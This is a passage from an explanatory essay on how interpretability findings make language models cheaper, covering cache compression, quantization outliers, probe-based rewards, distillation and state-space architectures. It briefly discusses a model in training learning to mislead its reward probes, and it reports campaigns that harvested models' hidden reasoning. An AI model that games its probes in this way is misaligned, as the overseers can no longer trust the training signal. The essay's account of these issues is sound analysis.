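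α² + (1 − α²) Σ_i p_i²

where p_i is the weight on token i. For the first token, the sum of squared weights is 1. For a token that spreads its attention equally over n tokens, it is 1/n. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length of the first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 sixty-four tokens later. The model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between rounds of attention, pick up this difference and turn the first token into a very large vector with a fixed direction. All this happens within two layers, and heads in the rest of the network can then use that vector as a sink.

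This mechanism doesn't need a special start marker. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker from Llama-3.1-8B's input, the share of attention heads from the third layer on with a strong sink at the first position barely moved from 95.4%. In Mistral-7B, the share fell from about 88% to 2%, and the model's predictions improved slightly. They attribute the difference to Mistral's training with a sliding window, which keeps later tokens from attending directly to the first one. A method that exploits sinks in one family of models may not work in another.

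Peng and colleagues also devised two changes to training that help the sink form earlier. Models trained with either change outperformed an ordinary transformer and roughly matched one with gated attention, an architectural change with a similar purpose. The original research on sinks only helped engineers run existing models more cheaply, but this later work could make new models better.

Attention sinks persist as models grow. MIT Han Lab reports that Barbero and colleagues found them in 80% of the attention heads in Llama 3.1 405B.

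### Retrieval heads

StreamingLLM deletes the same tokens for every head, so the model loses access to older text. A less drastic approach is to identify which heads use older text and shorten the cache only for the others.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that fetch information from a long text. They hid a sentence (the needle) in unrelated text and asked the model a question that it could answer only by repeating the needle. They counted a head as copying a token if the head gave its highest weight to that token in the needle at the moment when the model was generating the same token. A head's score is then

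retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copied / all tokens in the needle

They ran about 600 such tests on each model, varying the length of the text and the position of the needle. In every model, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. To check that the high-scoring heads were responsible for retrieval, they switched off the top 50. Every model's score on the test then fell below 50 out of 100, whereas switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still produced fluent text, but with made-up information. For example, when the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, the model's answer recommended the Golden Gate Bridge.

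Wu and colleagues took the idea of retrieval heads partly from research on induction heads, and they suggested that methods for compressing the KV cache should take retrieval heads into account. Six months later, DuoAttention did so. Two of Wu's colleagues, Guangxuan Xiao and Yao Fu, helped design it.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, defined retrieval heads differently, as heads whose restriction to sinks and recent tokens significantly changes the model's output. To find them, they gave each key-value head a gate α between 0 and 1 and mixed two versions of its output:

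output = α × (attention to all tokens) + (1 − α) × (attention to sinks and recent tokens)

Every gate starts at 1. The model reads long texts containing ten random passkeys and has to repeat the passkeys. Training adjusts the gates to keep the model's internal state close to the original during this recall, while a penalty on the sum of the gates pushes each one toward zero. Only heads that rely on distant tokens keep a high value. The model's own parameters don't change, so the search takes a few hours on eight processors. Afterwards, heads with gates above a threshold keep a full cache, and the others, called streaming heads, keep only the sinks and recent tokens.

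In the example model, a full cache for 131,072 tokens takes 16 GiB. If half the key-value heads keep only 64 sink tokens and 256 recent ones, their share falls from 8 GiB to 20 MiB, and the total falls to about 8 GiB.

The measured savings depend on how a model's attention heads share keys and values. Each head has its own set in multi-head attention, while several heads share one set in grouped-query attention, which is common in newer models.

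| | Multi-head attention (Llama-2-7B) | Grouped-query attention (Llama-3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value heads with a full cache | 25% | 50% |
| Reduction in memory | Up to 2.55-fold | Up to 1.67-fold |
| Speedup in generating tokens | Up to 2.18-fold | Up to 1.50-fold |
| Speedup in reading the prompt | Up to 1.73-fold | Up to 1.63-fold |

Memory use falls by a smaller percentage than the share of caches that are shortened, because the model's parameters take up as much space as before. Grouped-query models save less, probably because a whole group must keep distant tokens if even one head uses them. Their caches are also much smaller to begin with, so grouped-query attention, an architectural change that didn't depend on retrieval heads, had already provided part of the available saving. Combined with quantization, DuoAttention let Llama-3-8B handle 3.3 million tokens on one processor with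 80 GB of memory, 6.4 times as many as before.

The finding clearly came before the method here, but simpler engineering might have led to the method too. The DuoAttention team adapted the idea for their gates from earlier work on pruning image-recognition networks, and someone could have run the same search without having heard of retrieval heads. The gates also worked much better than a search based on attention scores, which is closer to how Wu and colleagues had identified retrieval heads. But gates trained on ordinary text gave worse results than gates trained on passkeys, because most words in ordinary text are predictable from the words just before them. Knowing that some heads specialize in retrieval gave the team a good reason to train on a retrieval task.

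There is less evidence from larger models. The memory and speed measurements come from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-70B scored 79.35% on a broad knowledge test with half its cache and 79.38% with the full cache. On a programming test, it scored 47.1% with half the cache and 47.9% with all of it. Both tasks were short, so they are a weak test of a method that deletes distant tokens. The saving should carry over to larger models if a similar share of their heads don't need those tokens.

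### Reasoning models and changing heads

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they fill the cache with their own text. *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that DuoAttention hurt these models much more than it hurt ordinary ones. The compressed models often kept reasoning until they ran out of space, without reaching an answer.

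They kept the gates but replaced the passkeys with 3,000 mathematics problems that the model could already solve. The training rewarded correct answers and penalized open gates, so a gate stayed open only if the head's distant tokens helped the model to reason. They tested the resulting method, RLKV, on 500 mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Key-value heads with a short cache | Correct answers | Speed |
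|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 78.6% | 1.19 |
| 40% | 79.6% | 1.56 |
| 50% | 77.6% | 1.80 |
| 60% | 73.8% | 2.06 |

The headline speedup of 2.06 therefore lowers the score by more than five percentage points, while a speedup of 1.56 does not lower it on this test. Most of the speedup comes from using the saved memory to serve more users at once. A slightly longer window helps a lot at higher compression. In a related test with twice as many sink and recent tokens, shortening 60% of the caches lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

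Du and colleagues learned which heads mattered for reasoning by running RLKV's compression search, and only afterwards studied what happened when they disrupted those heads. They tested models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether the same proportions hold in the much larger reasoning models that cost the most to run.

DuoAttention and RLKV both choose a fixed set of heads in advance. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the heads that retrieve information change from one token to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were retrieving at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. The overlap between the active heads and a fixed list of the 20 best retrieval heads (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.35, so roughly eight or nine of the 13 active heads were on the list.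 Switching off the heads active at each step did far more damage than switching off the same number from the fixed list.

This limits how much a fixed scheme can delete. If the software deletes a head's distant tokens and the head later needs them, the software has to recompute them. DuoAttention avoids much of the problem by keeping a full cache for a quarter or half of the key-value heads, far more than the 3% to 6% of attention heads that Wu and colleagues classed as retrieval heads. Choosing heads again at each step could save time, but the software would still have to store all the keys and values somewhere. Lin and colleagues found that the model's final hidden state predicts which heads will retrieve over the next few steps, so a future system might be able to fetch the keys and values those heads need from slower memory in time.

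Another 2026 finding has so far been less useful for compression. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a head's keys are often close to a weighted combination of the keys of two to five other heads, usually in the same layer. This pattern is almost absent before training. In a trained model, software can therefore store some heads' keys and values and reconstruct the rest. Doing so halved the cache, but average accuracy over five tests fell by 4.5 percentage points on Falcon3-10B, 5.5 on Qwen3-32B and 9.9 on Llama-3.1 8B. Halving the cache with DuoAttention usually reduced accuracy much less, though on different tests.

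### Massive activations and super weights

Outliers affect a different kind of saving, quantization, which rounds each number to one of a limited set of levels. In the simplest version, the levels are evenly spaced between the smallest and largest numbers in a group. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, so if the numbers run from −1 to 1, the levels are 2/15, or about 0.13, apart. If the group also contains a single value of 100, the spacing grows to 101/15, or about 6.7, and all the ordinary numbers round to the same level, which erases the differences between them.

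Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found activations of this kind in many models. When LLaMA2-7B processed a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations at a middle layer were massive. The largest was about 10,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-70B, some had values above 15,000.

Sun and colleagues then altered the massive activations to find out what they do. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead made almost no difference. The activations therefore work as constants that the model depends on but doesn't use to carry information about the text. They also occur at the tokens that serve as attention sinks, and they draw attention to those tokens. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with extra keys and values to serve as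 explicit constants, massive activations didn't develop.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced massive activations back to individual parameters, which they called super weights. Llama-7B has one. Setting it to zero cut average accuracy from 70% to 35% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. Setting 7,000 other very large parameters to zero lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. An engineer can find them by running a single prompt and looking for an early layer where the largest input and output both spike.

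To protect the massive activation during quantization, Yu and colleagues replaced it with a typical value, rounded everything else, and then put the original back. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text when both parameters and activations use 8 bits. SmoothQuant is an established method that rescales every channel of activations by amounts chosen using sample data.

| Model | Original (16-bit) | Simple 8-bit | 8-bit with the massive activation protected | SmoothQuant |
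|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 5.71 |
| Llama-13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 5.13 |
| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 | 4.20 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | Not compatible |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | Not compared |

On this and a second collection of text, protecting one activation gave the Llama models 71% to 83% of SmoothQuant's improvement without any sample data. The results are less impressive when compared with the original model. Protection undid about 60% of the damage in Llama-7B, 45% in Llama-30B and three quarters in OLMo-7B, but only 14% in Mistral-7B, where Yu and colleagues suspect that another part of the network already suppresses the activation.

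Engineers usually limit the harm from outlier parameters by quantizing in small blocks, so each outlier affects only its own block. But every block needs its own scaling factor, which takes up memory. Yu and colleagues clipped the outliers in 4-bit models and restored only the super weight. Quality then fell more slowly as the blocks got larger, so engineers could use fewer blocks and produce a smaller file.

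Engineers had already achieved most of this saving with simpler methods. Researchers working on quantization had reported troublesome outliers by 2022, and two existing methods protected super weights before anyone had identified them. AWQ searches for scaling factors that reduce rounding errors, and in Llama-7B it had scaled up the super weight by a factor of 12. SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05% of values at 16 bits, and these always included the super weights. The interpretability research explained why such methods work and reduced the number of exceptions from hundreds of thousands to a handful, which hardware can handle more efficiently.

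Another approach is to let the model adapt to low precision during training. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, storing most of the parameters at 4.25 bits each in the later stages of training. The larger model fits on one 80 GB processor, whereas at 16 bits its 117 billion parameters would need about 234 GB. MIT Han Lab speculates that the learned sink term helped by preventing extreme activations.

Yu and colleagues tested nothing above 30 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well protection works at the largest scales. The outliers are still a practical problem in newer models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes activations in Gemma-3, an open-weight model from Google, that exceeded the largest number a common 16-bit format can represent. The software recorded them as infinite, which disrupted inference and further training.

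Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single input channel to one feed-forward layer controls whether a token develops massive activations. When the value in that channel passes a certain point, a few columns of the layer's parameters that already have the shape of a massive activation dominate its output. The channel gives engineers a more precise target for intervention than the activation itself, but identifying it does not by itself make a model cheaper to run.

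An attempt to use super weights to make training cheaper failed. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes experiments that trained only 100 to 8,192 selected parameters and froze the rest, and others that also trained the parameters immediately around the selected ones.

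## Findings that make models cheaper to train or copy

Judging a model's answers can be a large part of the cost of training it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a prompt, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that earn a high score, or reward. Scoring costs almost nothing when a program can run the model's code or check its arithmetic, but far more when somebody has to look up every factual claim in a biography. A model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, so a probe can roughly estimate its truth much more cheaply.

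### Rewards from a model's own activations

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes in this way to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-3. They all work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. The company's web summary of the paper, also titled *Features as Rewards*, advertises its product Silico, so Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result.

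The probes needed labeled examples. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions four times each, on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out nearly 5 million factual claims in the answers and checked them with web searches. It found no support for 23% of them. Gemma then had to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions properly withdrew the claim.

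Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels:

1. A localization probe finds the words that make up each claim.
2. A classification probe estimates how likely the claim is to be false.
3. A correction probe estimates how likely a correction is to have fixed the error.
4. A retraction probe does the same for retractions.

During reinforcement learning, whenever the classification probe flagged a claim, Gemma generated 32 responses to it. The correction or retraction probe scored each response, and the score became the reward. Retractions received about a third less reward than corrections of the same quality, because withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it. Gemma also checked that each response was readable and specific, and responses that failed received no reward or a small penalty.

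The reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can raise its reward only by writing different text. If the probes had read the activations of the model in training, training could have changed those activations to raise the scores without making the text more accurate. Training might still favor text that misleads the probes, but this doesn't seem to have happened much. After 360 training steps (updates to the parameters), the probes were about as good at picking out successful responses as before, even when they read the trained model's activations.

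### What the 58% consists of

The headline 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the trained model and the probes together. The table gives averages over three runs, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Setup | False claims per answer | Reduction from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with its corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
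| The same, after counting the errors that the insertions resolved | 7.4 | 58% |

Only 10 percentage points of the reduction in hallucinations come from a change in the model's ordinary behavior. Another 35 come from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after corrections and retractions are inserted into it. The remaining 13 are the net effect of those insertions on the claims they address. Much of the reduction doesn't depend on the training, since the original model with the same probes and inserted responses already had 31% fewer hallucinations.

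The trained model cut errors without saying less. On its own, it still made about 63 claims per answer, and its scores on standard tests barely changed. But it almost never stood by a claim that the classification probe had flagged, probably because the training gave no reward for doing so. The probe wrongly flagged a true claim slightly less than once per answer, and the trained model changed or withdrew the claim almost every time. The original model kept such claims in roughly 30% to 45% of cases. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken insertion disrupted the rest of the text. In one, the model retracted its account of a court case, saying it had never heard of the case, and then kept discussing it and retracting what it said.

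Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the final results, so any consistent mistakes in its fact-checking would affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

### Cheaper supervision or a new capability?

Each training step needed 32,768 rewards. With Gemini as the judge, at $35 per thousand web searches, 300 steps would have cost at least $344,064. Computing the same number of rewards with the probes cost $3,818, about one-ninetieth as much. The company's summary gives slightly different figures, in which roughly $2,500 paid for about 360 steps with the probes but would have paid for only 3 to 5 with Gemini. At the paper's prices, $2,500 would have paid for about two steps with Gemini.

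This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. Gemini checked the claims in batches of ten, and checked each batch twice, for a total of about a million requests. It also graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. If each request cost as much as one web search, the labels cost roughly $58,000. For a single training run, the probes would then be five or six times cheaper than the judge instead of 90 times. The saving grows if a developer uses the same probes for many runs. It would probably shrink for a larger model, because the frozen copy would cost more to run but the price of a web search would stay the same.

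Without the probes, a developer with a few thousand dollars to spend on rewards could afford only two or three training steps, which would have almost no effect, so for that developer the probes provide a new capability. But a leading company could easily afford $344,064, and it may already have models that hallucinate less than the improved Gemma. The probes also learned from Gemini's verdicts, so they reproduce a stronger model's judgment at lower cost and can't be expected to improve on it. By the tests set out earlier, the result is cost-reducing. It would also be frontier-advancing if the cost of checking facts were holding back the best models, but an experiment on a model with 12 billion parameters can't show whether it is.

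There is good evidence that reading Gemma's activations gave Prasad and colleagues information they could not have got by asking the model. They had the original model write 256 responses to each flagged claim and compared two ways of choosing the best one. Choosing with probes that read the activations resolved 34% of the false claims the system had caught, compared with 22% when Gemma graded its own responses in words. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own grades made the model hallucinate more.

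Another alternative is an ordinary reward model, which reads only text and could learn from the same labels. Prasad and colleagues argue that such models are easier to exploit, but their main results don't include one, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from interpretability and how much from replacing a slow judge with any fast one. The probes also reveal little about how Gemma works. They count as interpretability under a broad definition like Potts's, but not under one that requires reverse engineering.

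Google, a much larger developer, has added probes to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A company that already runs probes on its models would need little new infrastructure to try them as rewards.

The reward probes are an early step toward a larger aim, which Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes as choosing what a model learns from each training example. For example, a model trained on math solutions written in a pirate's voice gets better at math but also starts to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split the update to the model into labeled parts, so a developer could keep the math and discard the pirate voice. If this worked in general, models could learn from fewer examples. According to the essay, the company's current techniques mostly shape relatively simple behaviors.

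### Choosing the training data

Another way to reduce training compute is to identify which examples are worth keeping. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether it gets better or worse, but repeating this for every example would take far too much compute. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, applied them to robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. For a demonstration ξ, the influence is

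influence(ξ) = −∇J · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ)

where ℓ(ξ) is the robot's error in imitating the demonstration, and J is its expected result when it attempts the task. The two gradients, marked ∇, describe how each quantity changes when the parameters change slightly. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current parameters, which determines how far they would move if one demonstration counted for more. A positive influence means that giving the demonstration more weight should make the robot succeed more often.

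Nobody can calculate J directly because it depends on how the physical world responds to the robot. Agia and colleagues instead let the trained robot attempt the task several times and scored each attempt +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in an attempt, they estimated how much each demonstrated action had made the robot more likely to take it. They added up these estimates for each demonstration, weighting each estimate by the attempt's score. If a robot tends to drop a cup after a movement it learned mainly from one demonstration, that demonstration gets a low total.

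Robots trained on less than 33% of the demonstrations, chosen this way, matched or beat the best previous results on RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks. Agia and colleagues report similar gains with physical robots. Choosing demonstrations by simpler measures of quality sometimes worked worse than choosing at random.

Before ranking the demonstrations, somebody had to record all of them, train a first robot on them and watch it succeed and fail, so the whole process did not become three times cheaper. The method saves money when a developer trains again on the shorter list or uses the ranking to decide which new demonstrations to add. Some of the benefit is better performance rather than lower cost, because the largest gains came from data of mixed quality, where developers can use the ranking to remove demonstrations that hurt performance.

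Influence functions link behavior to training data without explaining the computation in between, so it is debatable whether they count as interpretability. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) includes them. It cites the robot result as a success, along with older work that used influence functions to find mislabeled examples. It also says that successful applications, of this kind and others, are a relatively small fraction of interpretability research.

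For language models, researchers have tried similar methods on both pretraining and fine-tuning data. This is easier than with robots in one respect, because a developer can measure prediction error without running a physical machine. But the amount of data is a serious obstacle, because an influence score requires the gradient for each example, which takes about as much computation as training on that example once. Scoring an entire pretraining collection with the full model would therefore take about as much computation as the training run it was meant to shorten. The approach makes more sense for small fine-tuning sets, or if scores from a small model can guide the training of a large one.

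A 2026 method for language models avoids gradients by using a probe. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) deals with a kind of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them and the computation is wasted. If a model writes eight answers to each prompt and has a 95% chance of getting each one right, all eight are right about 66% of the time. With a 50% chance, they are all right or all wrong less than 1% of the time.

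The method draws 24 candidate prompts before each round and uses the model's activations at the end of each prompt to predict the model's chance of success on it. Training can then concentrate on prompts where that chance is close to one half. The model only has to read the prompt for this prediction. By contrast, one way of giving partial credit within an answer has the model write four continuations from each of several points, and these continuations made up 91% of all the tokens it generated. Like the reward probes, the predictor requires no explanation of how the model solves a problem.

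### Copying from outputs

Distillation can save far more than any of these methods. The developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers as ordinary text, which doesn't require knowledge of the stronger model's internals, even its number of layers.

Leading companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In 2026, they also accused rivals of distilling them without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed three campaigns against its model Claude to Chinese developers, who had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

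| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of answers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

When a new version of Claude came out during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its requests to the new version within 24 hours. Switching that quickly would have been difficult with a method that depends on studying a particular model's internals. DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks, which made Claude a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues used Gemini for a similar purpose, but then trained probes to do most of the grading.

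The US government made similar accusations in September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that three agencies named six Chinese companies, which they said had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

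These statements are better evidence that copying took place than of how much it achieved. Anthropic says that rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But it competes with these companies and uses the claim to argue for export controls on advanced chips, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a rival's model improved. The quantities suggest that copying on this scale supplements ordinary training, and that a company still needs a capable model of its own to start from. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, while developers train large language models on trillions.

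Some of the most valuable text is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which companies often hide from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began by early July 2026 and got models to reproduce this hidden reasoning. The operators did this through ordinary interaction with the models, without breaking encryption or getting into a database.

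Defenses against copying also focus on access to text. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90% to 99%. These safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). If copying has been as important as the companies say, developers who relied on it should now find it harder to keep up, though they may have other sources. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points out that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop than direct harvesting.

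### Whether knowledge of internals helps with copying

Engineers can train a small model to match a larger one's activations as well as its outputs, but they need the larger model's parameters. Companies that distill their own models have these parameters, as does anyone who starts from an open-weight model. Rivals that pay for access to Claude or GPT and harvest its answers don't, so they can't use this technique. They could still use probes on their own models, for example to decide which harvested answers to train on.

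The fine-tuning experiments in *Features as Rewards* come closest to testing whether internals help. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma on the same labeled corrections and retractions they had used for the reward probes. With the classification probe and inserted responses, this model had 39.4% fewer hallucinations than the original, compared with 58% fewer for the model trained on probe rewards. Without the probe and inserted responses, it made as many false claims as before fine-tuning. Choosing the best of 32 responses explains very little of the difference, since the probe-rewarded model's reduction was still about 57% without it.

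This suggests that a developer can get more out of a stronger model's judgments by using them to train probes than by training a model to imitate them directly. But the fine-tuning result comes from a single run, and the two methods differ in more than their use of activations. Reinforcement learning trained the model on a huge number of fresh responses, while fine-tuning used a fixed set. A text-only reward model might have closed much of the gap.

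Interpretability can therefore explain very little of the copying that companies and governments complained about in 2026, which depended on access to text, many accounts and enough chips to train on the results. It could matter more when a developer wants to transfer a narrow skill that is expensive to check, provided the developer has the parameters of the model it is training and can pay to have a stronger model produce the first set of labels.

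## Findings that changed model architecture

Interpretability is most likely to raise peak capability by improving the design of new models, since a better design can get more performance from the same training budget. The strongest candidates for such improvements are a family of layers that replace attention, a gate added to the output of attention, and newer ways of representing token positions.

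### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains the tokens

D K B F D

and a model has to predict the next one. An induction head raises the probability of K, because K followed D earlier. In a transformer, this takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer lets each token draw information from the token just before it, so the activations at K record that D came first. The induction head compares the current token, D, with these records, finds the match at K and copies K into the prediction. Neither head depends on what D and K mean, so the pair also works on sequences that never occurred in training.

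Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers, meaning their ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without changing their parameters. This gave people designing alternatives to attention a possible test that takes little compute. If a new kind of layer can't do induction, it will probably make a poor language model.

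### H3

The designers of H3 were working on state space models, which summarize the text so far in a fixed-size list of numbers called the state. For an input u_i at token i,

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

where x_i is the state, y_i is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices that the model learns. The state doesn't grow, so there is no KV cache and a new token costs the same however long the text is. But these models had been much worse than transformers at predicting text.

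To find out why, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* trained small two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a marker appears once in a random sequence and again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model sees a series of key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and has to give its value. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with two existing state space models for comparison.

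| Layer | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The team concluded that the older layers lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens in different places. H3 provides both by combining two state space models (SSMs) with two multiplications:

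output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Here Q, K and V are computed from each token, much like the queries, keys and values in attention, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. The shift SSM holds the last few tokens, while the diagonal SSM can hold information for the rest of the text. In the example, one part of the layer handles the key "a". When 2 arrives, the shift SSM still holds "a", so the inner multiplication lets 2 through and the diagonal SSM stores it. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication releases the stored 2.

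The team then trained 125-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens of web text and measured their perplexity. They also tried hybrids, in which two of the twelve layers use ordinary attention.

| Model | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | Not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6. H3 without attention closed most of the gap between state space models and transformers, so the induction test had identified a real weakness. The H3 hybrid beat the transformer by one point, and the Gated State Spaces hybrid beat it by 0.8. The Gated State Spaces layer had almost completely failed the induction test, so the hybrid's two attention layers presumably did the induction. The design inspired by induction heads therefore accounts for only about 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid's lead.

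Larger hybrids also did well. The hybrid with 2.7 billion parameters had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a public collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. However, other people had trained GPT-Neo earlier, so the training budgets may not have been equal.

The gain in speed is clearer. The table shows how many tokens 1.3-billion-parameter models generated per second on one processor.

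| Prompt length | Transformer | H3 hybrid | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 1,340 | 1,980 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 tokens | 770 | 1,580 | 2.1 |
| 1,536 tokens | 520 | 1,240 | 2.4 |

The advantage grows with text length because the transformer has to read an ever larger cache. This saving comes from the fixed-size state, which state space models had before anyone tested them on induction. Interpretability helped make an efficient layer good enough to use. By the two tests set out earlier, H3 mainly made existing capability cheaper, with weak evidence from small models that it could also improve performance on a fixed budget.

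### How much Mamba owes to induction heads

Several later architectures continued this work. Hyena (2023) kept H3's layout but replaced its main state space model with a very long convolution. Its designers also credited research on induction heads. Based (2024) combined a short attention window with linear attention, a form of attention without softmax that can run with a fixed-size state. Potts cites H3 and Based as improvements that resulted from the discovery of induction heads. Orgad and colleagues say that induction heads also directly influenced the selective state updates in Mamba, a better-known architecture.

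Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, started from the fact that earlier state space models apply the same matrices to every token, so they treat a filler word like "um" in the same way as a name. In Mamba, some of these parameters depend on the current token. In the simplest case, the update is

g_t = σ(w · x_t + b)

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where h_t is the state, x_t is the input, w and b are learned, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When g_t is close to 0, the layer ignores the token and keeps its state. When g_t is close to 1, the token replaces the state.

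Gu and Dao's paper partly supports the claim by Orgad and colleagues. Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from two artificial tasks. One is induction, for which they cite Olsson and colleagues. In their example, after a text mentions "Harry Potter", the model should predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. The other task, selective copying, requires a model to repeat certain tokens and skip the filler scattered between them. It is a variant of an old memory test for recurrent networks, which, like Gu and Dao's model, process text through a fixed-size state.

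Gu and Dao attribute their specific choices for the update itself to a different source, the gates in recurrent networks, which date from the 1990s. They also reject the H3 and Hyena teams' idea that multiplications like those in H3 are enough to make a layer respond to content. H3 scored 57.0% on selective copying, and replacing its inner layer with the selective one raised the score to 99.7%. Earlier researchers had tried limited forms of selection. The main obstacle was speed, because parameters that change with every token rule out the fast convolutions previously used to train state space models. Gu and Dao got around this with an algorithm that keeps the state in the processor's fastest memory.

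Induction heads helped Gu and Dao define the problem and test their solution, but "directly influencing" overstates their effect on the update rule. Interpretability also contributed less to the tests than it seems, since the H3 team credits the associative recall task to a 2016 paper on a different kind of memory, published six years before Olsson and colleagues' work. The research on induction heads provided a reason to think that such artificial tasks mattered for real language.

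In models with about 350 million parameters, selection lowered perplexity from 10.93 to 8.71. Mamba also solved the induction task on sequences of a million tokens after training on sequences of 256. No other method Gu and Dao tested worked on sequences more than twice as long as those it was trained on.

How Mamba compares with transformers depends on which transformer is used. Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on a set of standard tests, while Pythia averaged 59.1% with 2.8 billion parameters and 61.7% with 6.9 billion. This is the basis for the claim that Mamba matches transformers twice its size. But Pythia lacked several improvements that had since become standard. When Gu and Dao trained transformers with those improvements, at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba performed only about as well for the same training compute. It did generate text with four to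 five times the throughput of a similar-sized transformer. Mamba was therefore much cheaper to run at the sizes tested, though Gu and Dao acknowledged that larger models might give different results.

### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

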